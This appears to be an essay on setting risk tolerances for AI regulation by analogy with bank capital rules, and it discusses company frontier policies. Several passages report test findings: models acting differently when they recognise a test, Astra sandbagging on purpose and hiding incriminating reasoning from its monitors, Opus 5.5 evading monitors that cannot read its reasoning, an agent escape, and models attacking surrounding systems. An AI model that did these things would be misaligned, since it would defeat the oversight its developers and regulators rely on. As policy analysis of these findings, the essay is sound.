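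Economists disagree even about whether some features of the financial system make crises more or less likely. More competition between banks may push them into riskier lending by squeezing their profits. It may also make crises less likely, because borrowers who pay lower interest rates are less likely to default. Demekas reports that the evidence is inconclusive, so an expert who included competition in Z would have to guess whether it raises or lowers the risk.

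### Who chooses what

In *Microprudential Versus Macroprudential Supervision* (2015), Tucker builds a resilience standard from a tolerance for crises, a picture of how the financial system transmits losses, and a view of the process that generates shocks. He regards the last two as matters for scientific inquiry, but thinks the tolerance for crises has to come from a democratic process.

He would give politicians the final say because a safer financial system may make a country poorer. Most economists think that higher inflation can't bring lasting growth, so it does little harm if central bankers define price stability themselves, as they do in the euro area. Nobody knows whether accepting a higher risk of financial crises can bring lasting growth. Tucker (2016), in *The Design and Governance of Financial Stability Regimes*, points out that governments have not banned the practices that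 make banks fragile, such as borrowing short-term to lend long-term, partly because a ban might make people poorer.

He also thinks the tolerance should be a set of limits instead of a single probability. Crises come in degrees, and society may care more about keeping payments running at all times than about keeping loans available.

Tucker's division is right about who should choose p*, but the toy model shows how much it leaves to the experts. Cutting a from 16/70 to 8/70 lowers the capital requirement by the same amount as doubling the tolerated probability from 1 in 70 to 1 in 35. Parliament would debate a change to the tolerated probability, but the equivalent change to a could appear in a technical annex. Politicians would therefore have to decide how cautious the choice of a should be, as with the rule for combining experts' estimates.

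Politicians have never chosen p* for banks. Cecchetti and Tucker, who both held senior posts while officials were writing the Basel rules, admit that nobody has explained or debated what probability of crisis those rules leave open. The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed Basel III at their Seoul summit in 2010, and the EU's Council and Parliament wrote the Basel standard into EU law. But they approved percentages of capital without an accompanying crisis probability.

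Inferring a tolerated crisis probability from a capital requirement also requires g, so Tucker overstates the case when he says that Basel III reveals the underlying standard without defining it. He puts the new equity requirement for big banks at around 10%. In the toy model, that implies a crisis every 140 years if a is 16/70 and every 280 years if a is 8/70.

### Why mistakes are hard to notice

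A central bank that sets interest rates too low will see firms struggling to meet demand, and then wages and prices rising, so it knows to raise rates. Tucker argues that officials responsible for financial stability don't yet know which variables would show that their settings are wrong.

He makes this argument specifically against using capital rules to smooth out lending booms, a policy that could even have the opposite of its intended effect. Regulators see confidential information about banks, so when they raise capital requirements, investors learn something about that information. Investors who had thought the banks were sound may become alarmed, and credit will become scarce. If investors were already worried, they may be relieved, and credit may get cheaper.

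Cecchetti and Tucker therefore want regulators to aim only at resilience, since more capital does help a bank survive losses. This supports requiring more capital but doesn't show how much to require. A regulator can be confident that 8% is safer than 6% without ever finding out whether crises at 8% would come every 70 years or every 35.

Regulators also have to revise the requirements when the world changes. Tucker's rule is that the tolerance stays fixed. In *Is the Financial System Sufficiently Resilient?*, Tucker (2018) gives a case where he thinks regulators should have raised the requirements but didn't. The interest rate at which an economy neither overheats nor slumps appeared to have fallen since they worked out the Basel III figures. With rates already near zero, a central bank has less room to cut them in a recession, so more borrowers default, and banks need more capital to be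 as safe as before. In the toy model, this is a rise in a. If a doubled, a requirement of 6% would have to become 8% to keep p* the same.

He admits that his evidence is modest. He cites simulations from 2010 in which each extra point of required capital cut output by 0.21% if central banks responded with lower interest rates, and by 0.34% if they didn't. The simulations estimated the cost of moving to stricter rules, not the effects of a crisis, but they do suggest that losing the ability to cut rates makes a bad shock noticeably worse, as his argument requires.

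### What bank regulators can test

Regulators do check some of the probabilities that banks give them. A bank's model may estimate each day a trading loss that the bank should exceed on only one day in 100. Regulators call a day with a larger loss an exception. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), American banks subject to the rule must count their exceptions every quarter over the previous 250 business days. A correct model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average over that period.

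The Basel Committee sorts the results into green, yellow and red zones (its current rules call the yellow zone amber). The zone determines a multiplier that raises the bank's capital requirement for trading. The last two columns of the table below use the binomial distribution to compare a correct model with a faulty one whose figure the bank's losses exceed on three days in 100.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Correct model | Faulty model |
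|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 | 89% | 13% |
| Yellow | 5–9 | 1.70–1.92 | 11% | 65% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% | 22% |

The test misclassifies some models. About one correct model in nine falls in the yellow zone by chance, and one faulty model in eight gets a green result. The Basel Committee accepts that a correct model can produce a yellow result, but has supervisors raise the requirement because a faulty model is more likely to produce one. Still, everyone knows the rule in advance, and a faulty model rarely gets green results several years in a row.

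The rules for losses on loans rely on a probability that nobody can test in this way. According to Zimper, the Committee's official confidence level for absorbing a year's losses is 99.9%, so a bank that just meets the requirement should run out of capital once in a thousand years. Each bank provides one observation a year. By the rule of three, confirming the figure would take 3,000 bank-years without a failure, while confirming a daily 99% forecast takes 300 trading days, little more than a year. A hundred banks could in theory supply that many bank-years in three decades, but banks tend to fail in the same crises, so their records are not independent, and regulators have rewritten the rules more than once every three decades.

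The 99.9% was probably wrong under Basel II, the rules in force before the 2008 crisis. *99.9% - really?*, a Bank of Finland paper, points out that only a quarter to a half of the required capital had to be of a kind that absorbs losses. It estimates the true probability of staying solvent at 95–99%, which could mean a failure as often as once in 20 years. This estimate also comes from a model, but the low requirement for loss-absorbing capital is in the rules themselves.

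Tucker does a similar calculation. Basel II required banks to hold Tier 1 capital, the higher-quality part of their total capital, of at least 4% of risk-weighted assets, and at least half of that had to be shareholders' equity. But about half of that equity consisted of items such as goodwill, the premium a bank has paid when buying other companies, which is worth little if the bank fails. That left real equity of 1% of risk-weighted assets. Since risk-weighted assets averaged about half of total assets, a bank could have assets 200 times its real equity. Cecchetti and Tucker's design relies on Z being observable, but before 2008 the official Z was badly misleading even though it was observable.

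Even if the 99.9% figure is correct for each bank, it does not give the p that a parliament needs. Suppose 100 banks each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a year. If they fail independently, at least one fails about every ten years, and ten almost never fail together. If they all hold the same loans, they all fail together about once every thousand years. Regulators need a model of how the banks are connected to tell which case is closer to the truth.

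### Demekas's doubts

Dimitri Demekas, an economist at the London School of Economics, agrees with Tucker that politicians must choose the tolerance, but he is more doubtful that anyone can be held to it. Measures of systemic risk, the probability that a shock grows into a crisis, come from models, while an inflation rate is hard data.

He tests financial stability policy against four conditions for delegation, taken from the economists Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini, that closely resemble Tucker's. He thinks monetary policy broadly meets all four, but financial stability meets only one, which is that politicians can't credibly commit to doing the job themselves. The goal is vague, people's tolerance for crises is poorly defined and probably changes, and measures such as limits on large mortgages fall hardest on particular groups. Officials who impose a visible burden today for an invisible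 benefit later will look as if they are acting on their own preferences.

Demekas proposes that the government pick one of the imperfect measures and state an arbitrary but transparent tolerance. The Federal Reserve already does something like this in its stress tests, which estimate whether banks would survive a hypothetical recession. In the harshest scenario, unemployment rises by three to five percentage points, or to at least 10% if that is higher. Demekas also wants parliament, an independent council or a body such as the International Monetary Fund to challenge the authority regularly and make it explain its decisions. He hopes people would gradually agree on how much risk they accept.

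Stress tests make a better public target than a probability because anyone can understand a recession with 10% unemployment. But banks that survive the chosen scenario may still be vulnerable to another, so a pass can create false confidence. It is also hard to choose how severe the scenario should be. Cecchetti and Tucker recall that the stress scenario in the American test of 2009 soon became the central forecast. Even so, the published results reassured investors enough for most of the large banks to raise new capital.

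Regulators publish the stress test scenario and the results but not their own models, because banks could adjust their portfolios to exploit them. Outsiders who see that a bank passed therefore can't check whether the test was any good. Tucker worries that officials under pressure from banks could relax the system through many small changes. Banks would protest if the rules got stricter, but hardly anyone else has the resources to notice when they get looser. He proposes that central bank staff publish a complete list of every tightening and loosening each year, and that an outside auditor check it.

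### What would Z and g be for AI?

For AI, n would describe the number and skill of people who try to misuse models, and how often AI agents try to get around their controls. Z would consist of things an inspector could check, such as how often a model gives dangerous help to a determined attacker, how hard it is to steal the model's weights, and how fast the developer can find and shut down an escaped agent. AI laws and company policies already use measurable stand-ins for risk, but nobody has derived them from a tolerated probability.

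Capital absorbs a bank's losses whether they come from bad mortgages, fraud or a war, but none of these safeguards works against every threat. A model that refuses every dangerous request doesn't stop a thief who copies its weights and removes the refusals, and a secure data center doesn't stop a paying customer who tricks the model. Z would therefore need an entry for every route to catastrophe, including those nobody has thought of.

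Bank regulators have a milder version of this problem. The *Financial System Resilience Index* (2024), from the British think tank nef, calls it dangerous to assume that strong individual banks add up to a strong system. It proposes seven measurable factors, including the diversity of financial firms, the connections between them and the size of the financial system relative to the economy. Experts can therefore disagree about what belongs in Z before they even consider g.

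The nearest thing to capital might be general preparation that limits damage whatever the cause, such as the capacity to make vaccines quickly or to run hospitals without the power grid. But these measures mostly reduce s, and AI developers don't control them, so an AI regulator would have to ask other parts of government to act.

The greater difficulty is that g would change whenever developers released a more capable generation of models. Suppose a safeguard score Z works like capital in the toy model, the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, and each new generation doubles the value of a.

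| Generation | a, per 10,000 | Required Z | Yearly risk if Z stays at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 8 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 32 | 10 | 2 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 64 | 12 | 4 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 128 | 14 | 8 in 10,000 |

If a doubles with each generation, a new generation arrives every six months, and the regulator needs a year to estimate a and enforce the result, the rules are always two generations old. The real risk is then four times the limit, even if every developer complies. The regulator could cover the delay by adding four points to every requirement, but only if it knew that a would double. If a rose eightfold with each generation, it would have to add twelve. Bank regulators have longer to react. The fall in interest rates that worried Tucker took years, and he could describe it while banks were still operating under the rules it had undermined.

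The regulator could instead block a release until it had estimated *a* for the new model. Developers would then bear the cost of the delay, and the public would no longer carry the extra risk. Politicians would have to decide how long a useful product should wait for a better estimate, because that is again a question of how much risk to tolerate.

A new generation of models could also break the link between Z and p. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test than it does in use, its safeguard score rises while the risk stays the same. No value of Z would then meet the target, so the inversion would have no solution. The same would happen if a model found a way around the safeguards that the score measures. Capital that existed only on paper had much the same effect on banks before 2008, but regulators could fix that by changing the definition of capital.

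With g changing this fast, readers can learn little from a published Z* alone. In the table, keeping the required score at 8 for two years lets the yearly risk rise to eight times the limit by the fourth generation. An AI regulator would need a stricter version of Tucker's annual list. For every new generation, it would have to publish the new Z* and state how much of the change came from a new estimate of a, how much from a new view of how well safeguards work, and whether parliament had changed the limit.

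## The measures AI laws and company policies use instead of probability

Governments and companies regulate AI through proxy targets, measurable things that stand in for the probability of catastrophe. Four are in use today.

| Proxy target | What people measure | Who sets the level |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | how many calculations it took to train a model | legislators |
| Capability threshold | whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing | mostly the developer |
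| Required safeguards | how well defenses stop misuse, theft and unauthorized actions by the model | mostly the developer |
| Safety case | whether a written argument that a system is safe enough convinces a reviewer | the reviewer, often the developer itself |

### How each proxy connects to risk

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Legislators like compute because developers can count it before release. More compute has usually produced more capable models, and more capable models can do more harm, but neither law quantifies either relationship. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the big AI companies' own association, recommends compute at best as a first filter, because some small models may be dangerous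 and many large ones harmless.

A fixed compute limit also gets looser over time. If developers needed only a third as much compute each year to reach the same ability, a rate used as an illustration in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model that takes 10²⁵ calculations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in two years. It would be just as dangerous, but would use only about a ninth of the EU's limit.

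Capability thresholds avoid this problem because testers check the dangerous ability directly. The Frontier Model Forum describes them as the most common type of threshold in company frameworks and as a compromise between compute limits and probabilities. Estimating a probability from an ability still requires a risk model, and companies have mostly described theirs in words.

Stelling and colleagues describe a process in which a company picks a measurable sign of danger and, for each level of danger, a measurable standard for its safeguards. The company then has to show, using a risk model, that meeting the standard keeps the remaining risk below its tolerance. If it can't meet the standard, it stops development or release until it can. But no company has published the numerical tolerance this requires, so there is no limit to compare the risk model's result with.

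A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Britain began requiring safety cases from offshore oil operators after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. For frontier AI, developers can argue that a model is unable to do something dangerous, that safeguards would stop it, or that it is unlikely to try. In AI, a safety case usually ends with a judgement that the risk is acceptable, though it could end with a probability below a legal limit. For future models, Anthropic now prefers such arguments to fixed lists of controls, which it found too rigid. It admits that one company's view of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

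### Astra reaches OpenAI's Critical level

A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, was at this level. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), it had concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level.

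Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the test's problems or answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had come to light more recently. Astra did much better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In sessions led by human experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

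This is strong evidence, because a working attack proves that a model can build one. The definition still leaves room for judgement because it refers to "many" hardened systems, and the experts' examples cover one browser and one operating system.

The designation led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning, and at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It also added monitoring that can stop a task, and warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

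OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Its framework defines severe harm but doesn't specify what probability of it is sufficiently small. The published figures can't supply one. On OpenAI's set of attempts to trick the model into forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If every attempt had the same independent chance, the probability that at least one of ten gets through would be

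1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

for Astra and 99.5% for Sol. The improvement per attempt is large, but a persistent attacker would still be more likely than not to get something. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other defenses behind the refusals, including filters and account monitoring. Turning 91.5% into a probability of catastrophe would require the number of serious attackers, the number of attempts each can make before OpenAI blocks them, and the share of successful requests that lead to major harm. OpenAI has published none of these.

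OpenAI wrote the definition, ran the tests, chose the safeguards and judged those safeguards sufficient. If California's account of the September escape is right, the controls on OpenAI's own development were still incomplete that month.

### Claude Opus 5.5 falls between two thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce expertise needed to develop new ones. The policy describes a well-funded team that could use the model in place of one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists to develop weapons at least as harmful as COVID-19.

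Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September, as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, though it has not shown that the model crosses CB-1. When it released Claude Mythos 5.1 earlier that month, it wrote that it was hard to say with full confidence whether any model crossed CB-1. It assumes that its strongest models do and adds real-time filters that block dangerous help.

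For CB-2, Anthropic relied on experts who probed Opus 5.5's abilities. They found that the model struggled to come up with new ideas, sometimes misrepresented scientific papers because it had relied on their abstracts, and made mistakes that users outside the field didn't notice. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace a specialist. The company still restricts access to biology research functions that could help make weapons, so its safeguards go beyond those for CB-1.

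Evidence that a model falls short of a threshold is weaker than evidence that it has crossed one. One working attack was enough to show what Astra could do, but no number of poor answers from Opus 5.5 can rule out that it would do better with a better-designed prompt, different tools or a more skilled user. Anthropic's finding is reasonable given what the experts saw, but it rests on an absence of evidence, which becomes less reassuring as models improve.

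Anthropic had also changed the definition of the CB-2 threshold in May 2026, four months before the release. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, the old definition covered models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the new one requires a model that can substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that makes an expert team much faster without replacing any of its experts might meet the old definition and not the new one. Since Anthropic never gave a probability for either definition, outsiders can't tell whether the change allows more risk.

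When Anthropic describes the risk itself, it uses words rather than numbers. It rated the catastrophic risk from Mythos 5.1's help with known weapons, with safeguards in place, as "low but not negligible". In August it raised its estimate of alignment risk, the risk that a model behaves in ways Anthropic did not intend, from very low to low, because the summer's incidents had made it less certain. A precursor should cause this kind of revision, but readers can't tell whether the estimate doubled or rose a hundredfold.

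### Europe lets providers write the criteria

The EU's Code of Practice applies to providers of models above the AI Act's compute threshold. A provider that signs its safety chapter must write a framework and give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. For each systemic risk, the provider must set its own measurable risk tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. If tiers don't suit a risk, the provider can define other acceptance criteria. It must also explain why the risk is acceptable at each tier, leave a safety margin, and hold back a model whose risk is not acceptable.

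This is stricter than a voluntary policy because a public body receives the document and can question it, and the Act allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover. But the Code doesn't set the acceptable level of risk. Two providers could both meet its formal requirements even if one's highest acceptable tier corresponds to an added risk of 1 in 100,000 a year and the other's to 1 in 1,000. If they leave risk estimates out of their tiers, which the Code allows, the AI Office could discover the difference only by estimating the risks itself.

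Another weakness of California's approach is that it may encourage vague commitments. Under SB 53, the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework. A broken promise to keep the success rate of attacks below 1% is much easier to prove than a broken promise of "appropriate" protection. This incentive depends on courts reading the law literally, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

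### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic described an earlier version of the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes this commitment as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic dropped the promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

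Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either.
- The US political climate had turned against regulation, so other developers were unlikely to face the same rules.
- The strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company. It cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible".

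It also argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now promises to delay development and release in only two situations, both of which require it to have a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and the promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show they have contained the risk, and it must match them. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 does not cross the threshold, so neither promise covered its release. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

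Reactions to the change were divided. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defense of it, pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. A commenter discussing the post on another forum replied that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi thought the company was giving up on hard commitments but praised it for admitting this before breaking them.

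Anthropic's argument about competition is a good one. If a limit on one company is pointless unless its rivals face the same limit, then someone with authority over all of them has to set it. Anthropic says much the same, recommending that third parties decide whether each developer's safety arguments are adequate. Currently, its chief executive and a designated officer propose changes to its policy, and its board approves them after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company. By comparison, the Governor of the Bank of England can't raise the inflation target to 4% after five years of high inflation.

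Anthropic publishes every version of its policy with a list of what changed. Stelling and colleagues found no such lists when other companies weakened their commitments. Anthropic's list shows nine versions in under three years, five of them between February and July 2026. Without a fixed risk tolerance, though, outsiders have nothing to judge each revision against.

### Why good scores stop meaning much

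Tests of dangerous abilities can no longer tell models apart once the models reach the top score. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so the test can't measure how much more it can do. According to *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a post on a discussion forum, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a 427-fold speedup in one test where Anthropic had set its threshold at 100-fold. Anthropic then relied mainly on general impressions and a survey of 16 employees to judge that the model couldn't do a researcher's job. Anthropic (2026) admitted in February that ruling out that level of ability required more subjective assessments than it would like. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi agreed with the decision to release the model but thought the process was breaking down.

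Developers can write harder tests, and for some purposes this has worked. Anthropic now uses a set of real engineering problems that its staff have solved. It thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score 85%. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8%, so the test can still measure improvement. But harder tests take time. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of how much its models help people with biological work, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.

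A developer who replaces a saturated test also can no longer compare new scores with old ones. Statisticians face the same problem when they change the basket of goods behind the inflation rate, and solve it by pricing the old and new baskets in the same period. AI developers could likewise run both tests on the same models, as OpenAI partly did when it tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on its new set of flaws.

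Models may also recognize that they are being tested. This can spoil tests of dangerous abilities as well as safeguards, because a test of ability works only if the model tries its best. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded when instructed to underperform on purpose and avoid detection. Astra was also better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that the company's monitors read, and less likely to reveal incriminating information there.

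These results come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so they don't show that Astra would hide its abilities without being asked. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break security rules overall. But a regulator who relies on a finding that a model is below a threshold needs to know that the model couldn't have faked the result, and that assurance is now weaker for Astra.

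Anthropic similarly reports that its monitors almost always caught Opus 5.5 carrying out a secret harmful task when they could read its reasoning. On one test where they could not read it, the model succeeded 49% of the time. A safety case built on monitoring therefore depends on the reasoning staying readable and honest, so a developer would have to check both with every new model.

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England writing about money, observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once officials use them for control. This is now called Goodhart's law, and it is usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the 1980s British ministers tried to reduce inflation by limiting growth in the money supply, but the link between money and prices proved too unstable to guide policy. In 1992 they began to target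 inflation itself.

AI regulators can't make the same switch because they can't observe what they care about. They have to keep using proxies and expect developers to adapt to them. A developer whose release depends on a test has a reason to train its model on similar problems, and the score then improves faster than the model's behavior elsewhere. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test that tempts a model to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. The difference may reflect a real improvement, and OpenAI reports progress on similar tests. But the test is modeled on an incident that everyone at the company knew about, so Astra's result is better evidence about a repeat of the July attack than about other kinds of failure.

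The usual ways to make a proxy harder to game are to keep tests secret, change them often and have outsiders run them. Each also makes the proxy harder for the public to follow. A secret test that changes every three months could catch a developer that trains for the test, but members of parliament couldn't tell from its results whether the risk had gone up or down.

### Derived proxies and free-standing ones

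Critics often say that compute limits and capability thresholds don't measure the risk of catastrophe. This is true of every proxy, but how damaging the criticism is depends on where the proxy came from. Some proxies are calculated from a stated risk tolerance, so a critic can check the calculation for errors. Others are free-standing, which means that somebody chose them without stating how much risk they were meant to allow.

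Take a parliament that sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year on AI-enabled biological catastrophes. Officials estimate, with invented numbers, that ten groups a year will try to misuse a model, and calculate that the limit holds if safeguards defeat 99% of attempts. A critic then shows that there are 50 such groups. The safeguards now let through five times as many attacks as the officials assumed, so the requirement should rise to 99.8%:

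10 × 1% = 50 × 0.2%

The officials have to accept this or dispute the number of groups. The original 99% was a bad translation of what parliament had decided, and the critic could prove it.

Now suppose a company announces a 99% standard without giving a tolerance. If the same critic shows that the world is more dangerous than people thought, the company can leave the standard unchanged. Nobody can show that this contradicts its earlier decision, because it never claimed to keep the risk below any particular level. A critic can still call the standard too weak, too vague or too easy to game, but each of these objections rests on the critic's own view of how much risk is acceptable.

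Almost none of the top-level thresholds used as AI proxies are derived from a stated probability of catastrophe, though some lower-level measures are derived from the thresholds above them. Anthropic's 85% is an estimate of the score a model would need to replace the company's researchers, so anyone with better evidence could argue for 70% or 95%. But the threshold itself, the ability to replace those researchers, isn't based on any stated probability. Anthropic has revised the threshold's wording twice since February, and the revisions concern what it means because there is no risk tolerance to compare them with. American reactor regulators can at least check their core damage benchmark against their health objectives.

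If nobody knows within a factor of 100 how many groups would attempt an attack, a calculation that ends in 99.8% looks more precise than it is, and a sensible expert's judgement that a certain ability is too dangerous to release unprotected may be just as good. That is a fair reason to start with proxies that are not derived from a probability, which is roughly how reactor regulation began. It is a weak reason to keep them, because even a rough derivation would show both sides that they should be arguing about the number of groups.

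### Private regulators and the problem of choosing an outcome

Hadfield and Clark (2023) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that AI systems are too complex for legislators and officials to regulate in detail, while industry standards leave value judgments to people voters don't control. They propose that governments set the required outcomes and license private regulators that can show they achieve them. Companies would have to buy services from a licensed regulator, and competition among regulators should encourage them to invent better methods, such as using AI to audit a bank's transactions continuously. A private regulator could work in many countries by getting a license in each. Clark works at Anthropic, and Hadfield was affiliated with OpenAI at the time, so both had ties to companies that such a system would regulate.

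California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed a voluntary version of this idea. The original bill would have had the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained a legal defense in lawsuits over harm from their models. Critics of such protection argue that people hurt by a certified developer's model would have a harder time winning compensation, and that the threat of lawsuits is one of the few existing pressures on developers.

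In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, Stout (2026) criticizes the general design, in which governments set safety goals and licensed verifiers check whether AI systems meet them. Stout objects that the verifiers depend for their income on the companies they assess, as credit-rating agencies did before 2008. They also need licenses, access to private systems and the power to withdraw certificates, so the state has to build much of what the market was supposed to replace. He prefers clear rules against specific kinds of misuse and checks on who gets access to the most dangerous capabilities. He grants that simulations suggest verification pushes companies to address underlying problems instead of just protecting themselves.

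Private AI regulators could have the same problem as credit rating agencies, but their laxity would be harder to detect. An agency that gave top marks to bad mortgage bonds was exposed when the borrowers stopped paying. If one private AI regulator kept its clients' combined risk of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 a year and a cheaper one allowed 1 in 1,000, their chances of going ten years without a catastrophe would be 99.9% and 99%. The government would almost certainly see two identical records, and companies would have good reason to choose the cheaper regulator.

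Hadfield and Clark's examples of outcomes are mostly frequent events, such as fraudulent transactions or illegal content online. They also allow outcomes stated as principles, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars, and they don't claim that their scheme would suit every case. Under a principle like "a reasonably low risk of catastrophe", each private regulator would choose its own number, which is the value judgement the scheme was supposed to return to elected politicians. If politicians instead set the limit at a probability of 1 in 10,000, the government could not check whether an applicant for a license met it.

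A government could check a measurable outcome that would precede a catastrophe. It could require that fewer than 1% of skilled attempts to get weapons help from a model succeed, and have its own staff make 300 attempts without warning the private regulator or the developer. If none succeeded, the rule of three would put the success rate below 1% with 95% confidence. It could test security the same way, by planting breaches and counting how many the developer found within an hour. Private regulators could then compete on how cheaply they met the standard, and a lenient one would fail the unannounced tests.

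Someone would still have to calculate that 1% from the tolerated probability of a catastrophe. If the private regulators did this, each would have a reason to assume few attackers and strong defenses, because developers would choose the most optimistic regulator. Before opening the market, the government would therefore have to do the calculation itself or adopt a single published one for every license.

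## What counts as missing the target, and who can tell

When inflation is more than one percentage point above or below 2%, the Governor of the Bank of England has to write a letter, whoever is to blame. A catastrophe target would need a similar rule for declaring a miss. The simplest rule would declare a miss when, and only when, a catastrophe happens. To see how often this would be wrong, suppose the target limits the risk of catastrophe to 1 in 10,000 a year, and compare a regulator that just meets it with one that has let the risk rise to 1 in 100 a year.

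| True annual risk | Catastrophe within ten years | No catastrophe within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, at the limit | 0.1% (wrongly blamed) | 99.9% (rightly cleared) |
| 1%, 100 times the limit | 9.6% (rightly blamed) | 90.4% (wrongly cleared) |

Under this rule, a regulator that misses its target goes undetected nine times out of ten. One that meets the target is seldom blamed, but when it is, officials lose their jobs over a risk that parliament had agreed to accept, since any limit above zero allows an occasional catastrophe.

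### After a catastrophe

Suppose the members of a parliamentary committee trust the regulator. They see only a 1% chance that the true risk is 1% a year and a 99% chance that it is 0.01%. If a catastrophe happens within the year, the probability that the risk was 1% becomes

(0.01 × 0.01) / (0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 50%

After a quiet year, the probability that the regulator missed its target falls from 1% to 0.99%. An official who started out undecided between the two possible risk levels would be 99% sure after a catastrophe that the target had been missed, so the verdict depends heavily on how much people trusted the regulator beforehand.

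| Belief beforehand that the risk was 1% | After a quiet year | After a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49.8% | 99% |
| 10% | 9.9% | 92% |
| 1% | 0.99% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.099% | 9% |

After the same disaster, one committee member could conclude that the regulator had almost certainly failed and another that it had probably been unlucky, without either making an error in reasoning.

This calculation uses only the fact that a catastrophe happened, but investigators can also read internal emails, question staff and reconstruct what the AI system did. If they find that the developer skipped a required test, and such lapses are ten times as common where the risk is 1% as where it is 0.01%, the committee's 50% becomes 91%. The factor of ten may be too high, though, because investigators search hard after a disaster and might find similar lapses at companies where nothing went wrong if they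 searched as hard there.

Inquiries and courts can investigate and hold a developer to account after an attack that kills 500 people or does $1 billion of damage. After human extinction, or a disaster that destroys the government, nobody could demand an explanation. The threat of being held to account afterward is therefore weakest for the worst outcomes. It is also weak for lesser ones if the company can't pay. Suppose a developer saves $10 million a year by skipping a safeguard, which raises the annual risk of catastrophe from 0.01% to 1%. On average it gains money unless it expects to pay more than about $1 billion after a catastrophe, so liability gives a company worth less than that little reason to keep the safeguard.

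### Findings that don't require a catastrophe

Parliament could instead define a miss by something that people can establish in a year when nothing has gone wrong.

| Finding | Who could establish it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The official risk estimate is above the limit | The regulator or an independent panel | The risk model, the experts' estimates and the published rule for combining them |
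| A developer has not taken a required measure | Inspectors | Test logs, unannounced tests and staff testimony |
| Someone has changed the risk model or an assumption without disclosing it | An auditor with access to every version, or a whistleblower | A dated log of assumptions |
| The official estimate is far from an independent one | A second team with no ties to the first | Two estimates for the same harm, period and AI systems |

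An estimate above the limit should count as a miss only if the developer keeps the system running. Otherwise the law would penalize analysts for finding a danger, which would give them a reason not to look for one.

The easiest way to game an estimate is to revise the risk model until it passes. Suppose a model multiplies five uncertain factors and the result is 4 in 10,000. If the analysts lower each factor by a quarter, the result is

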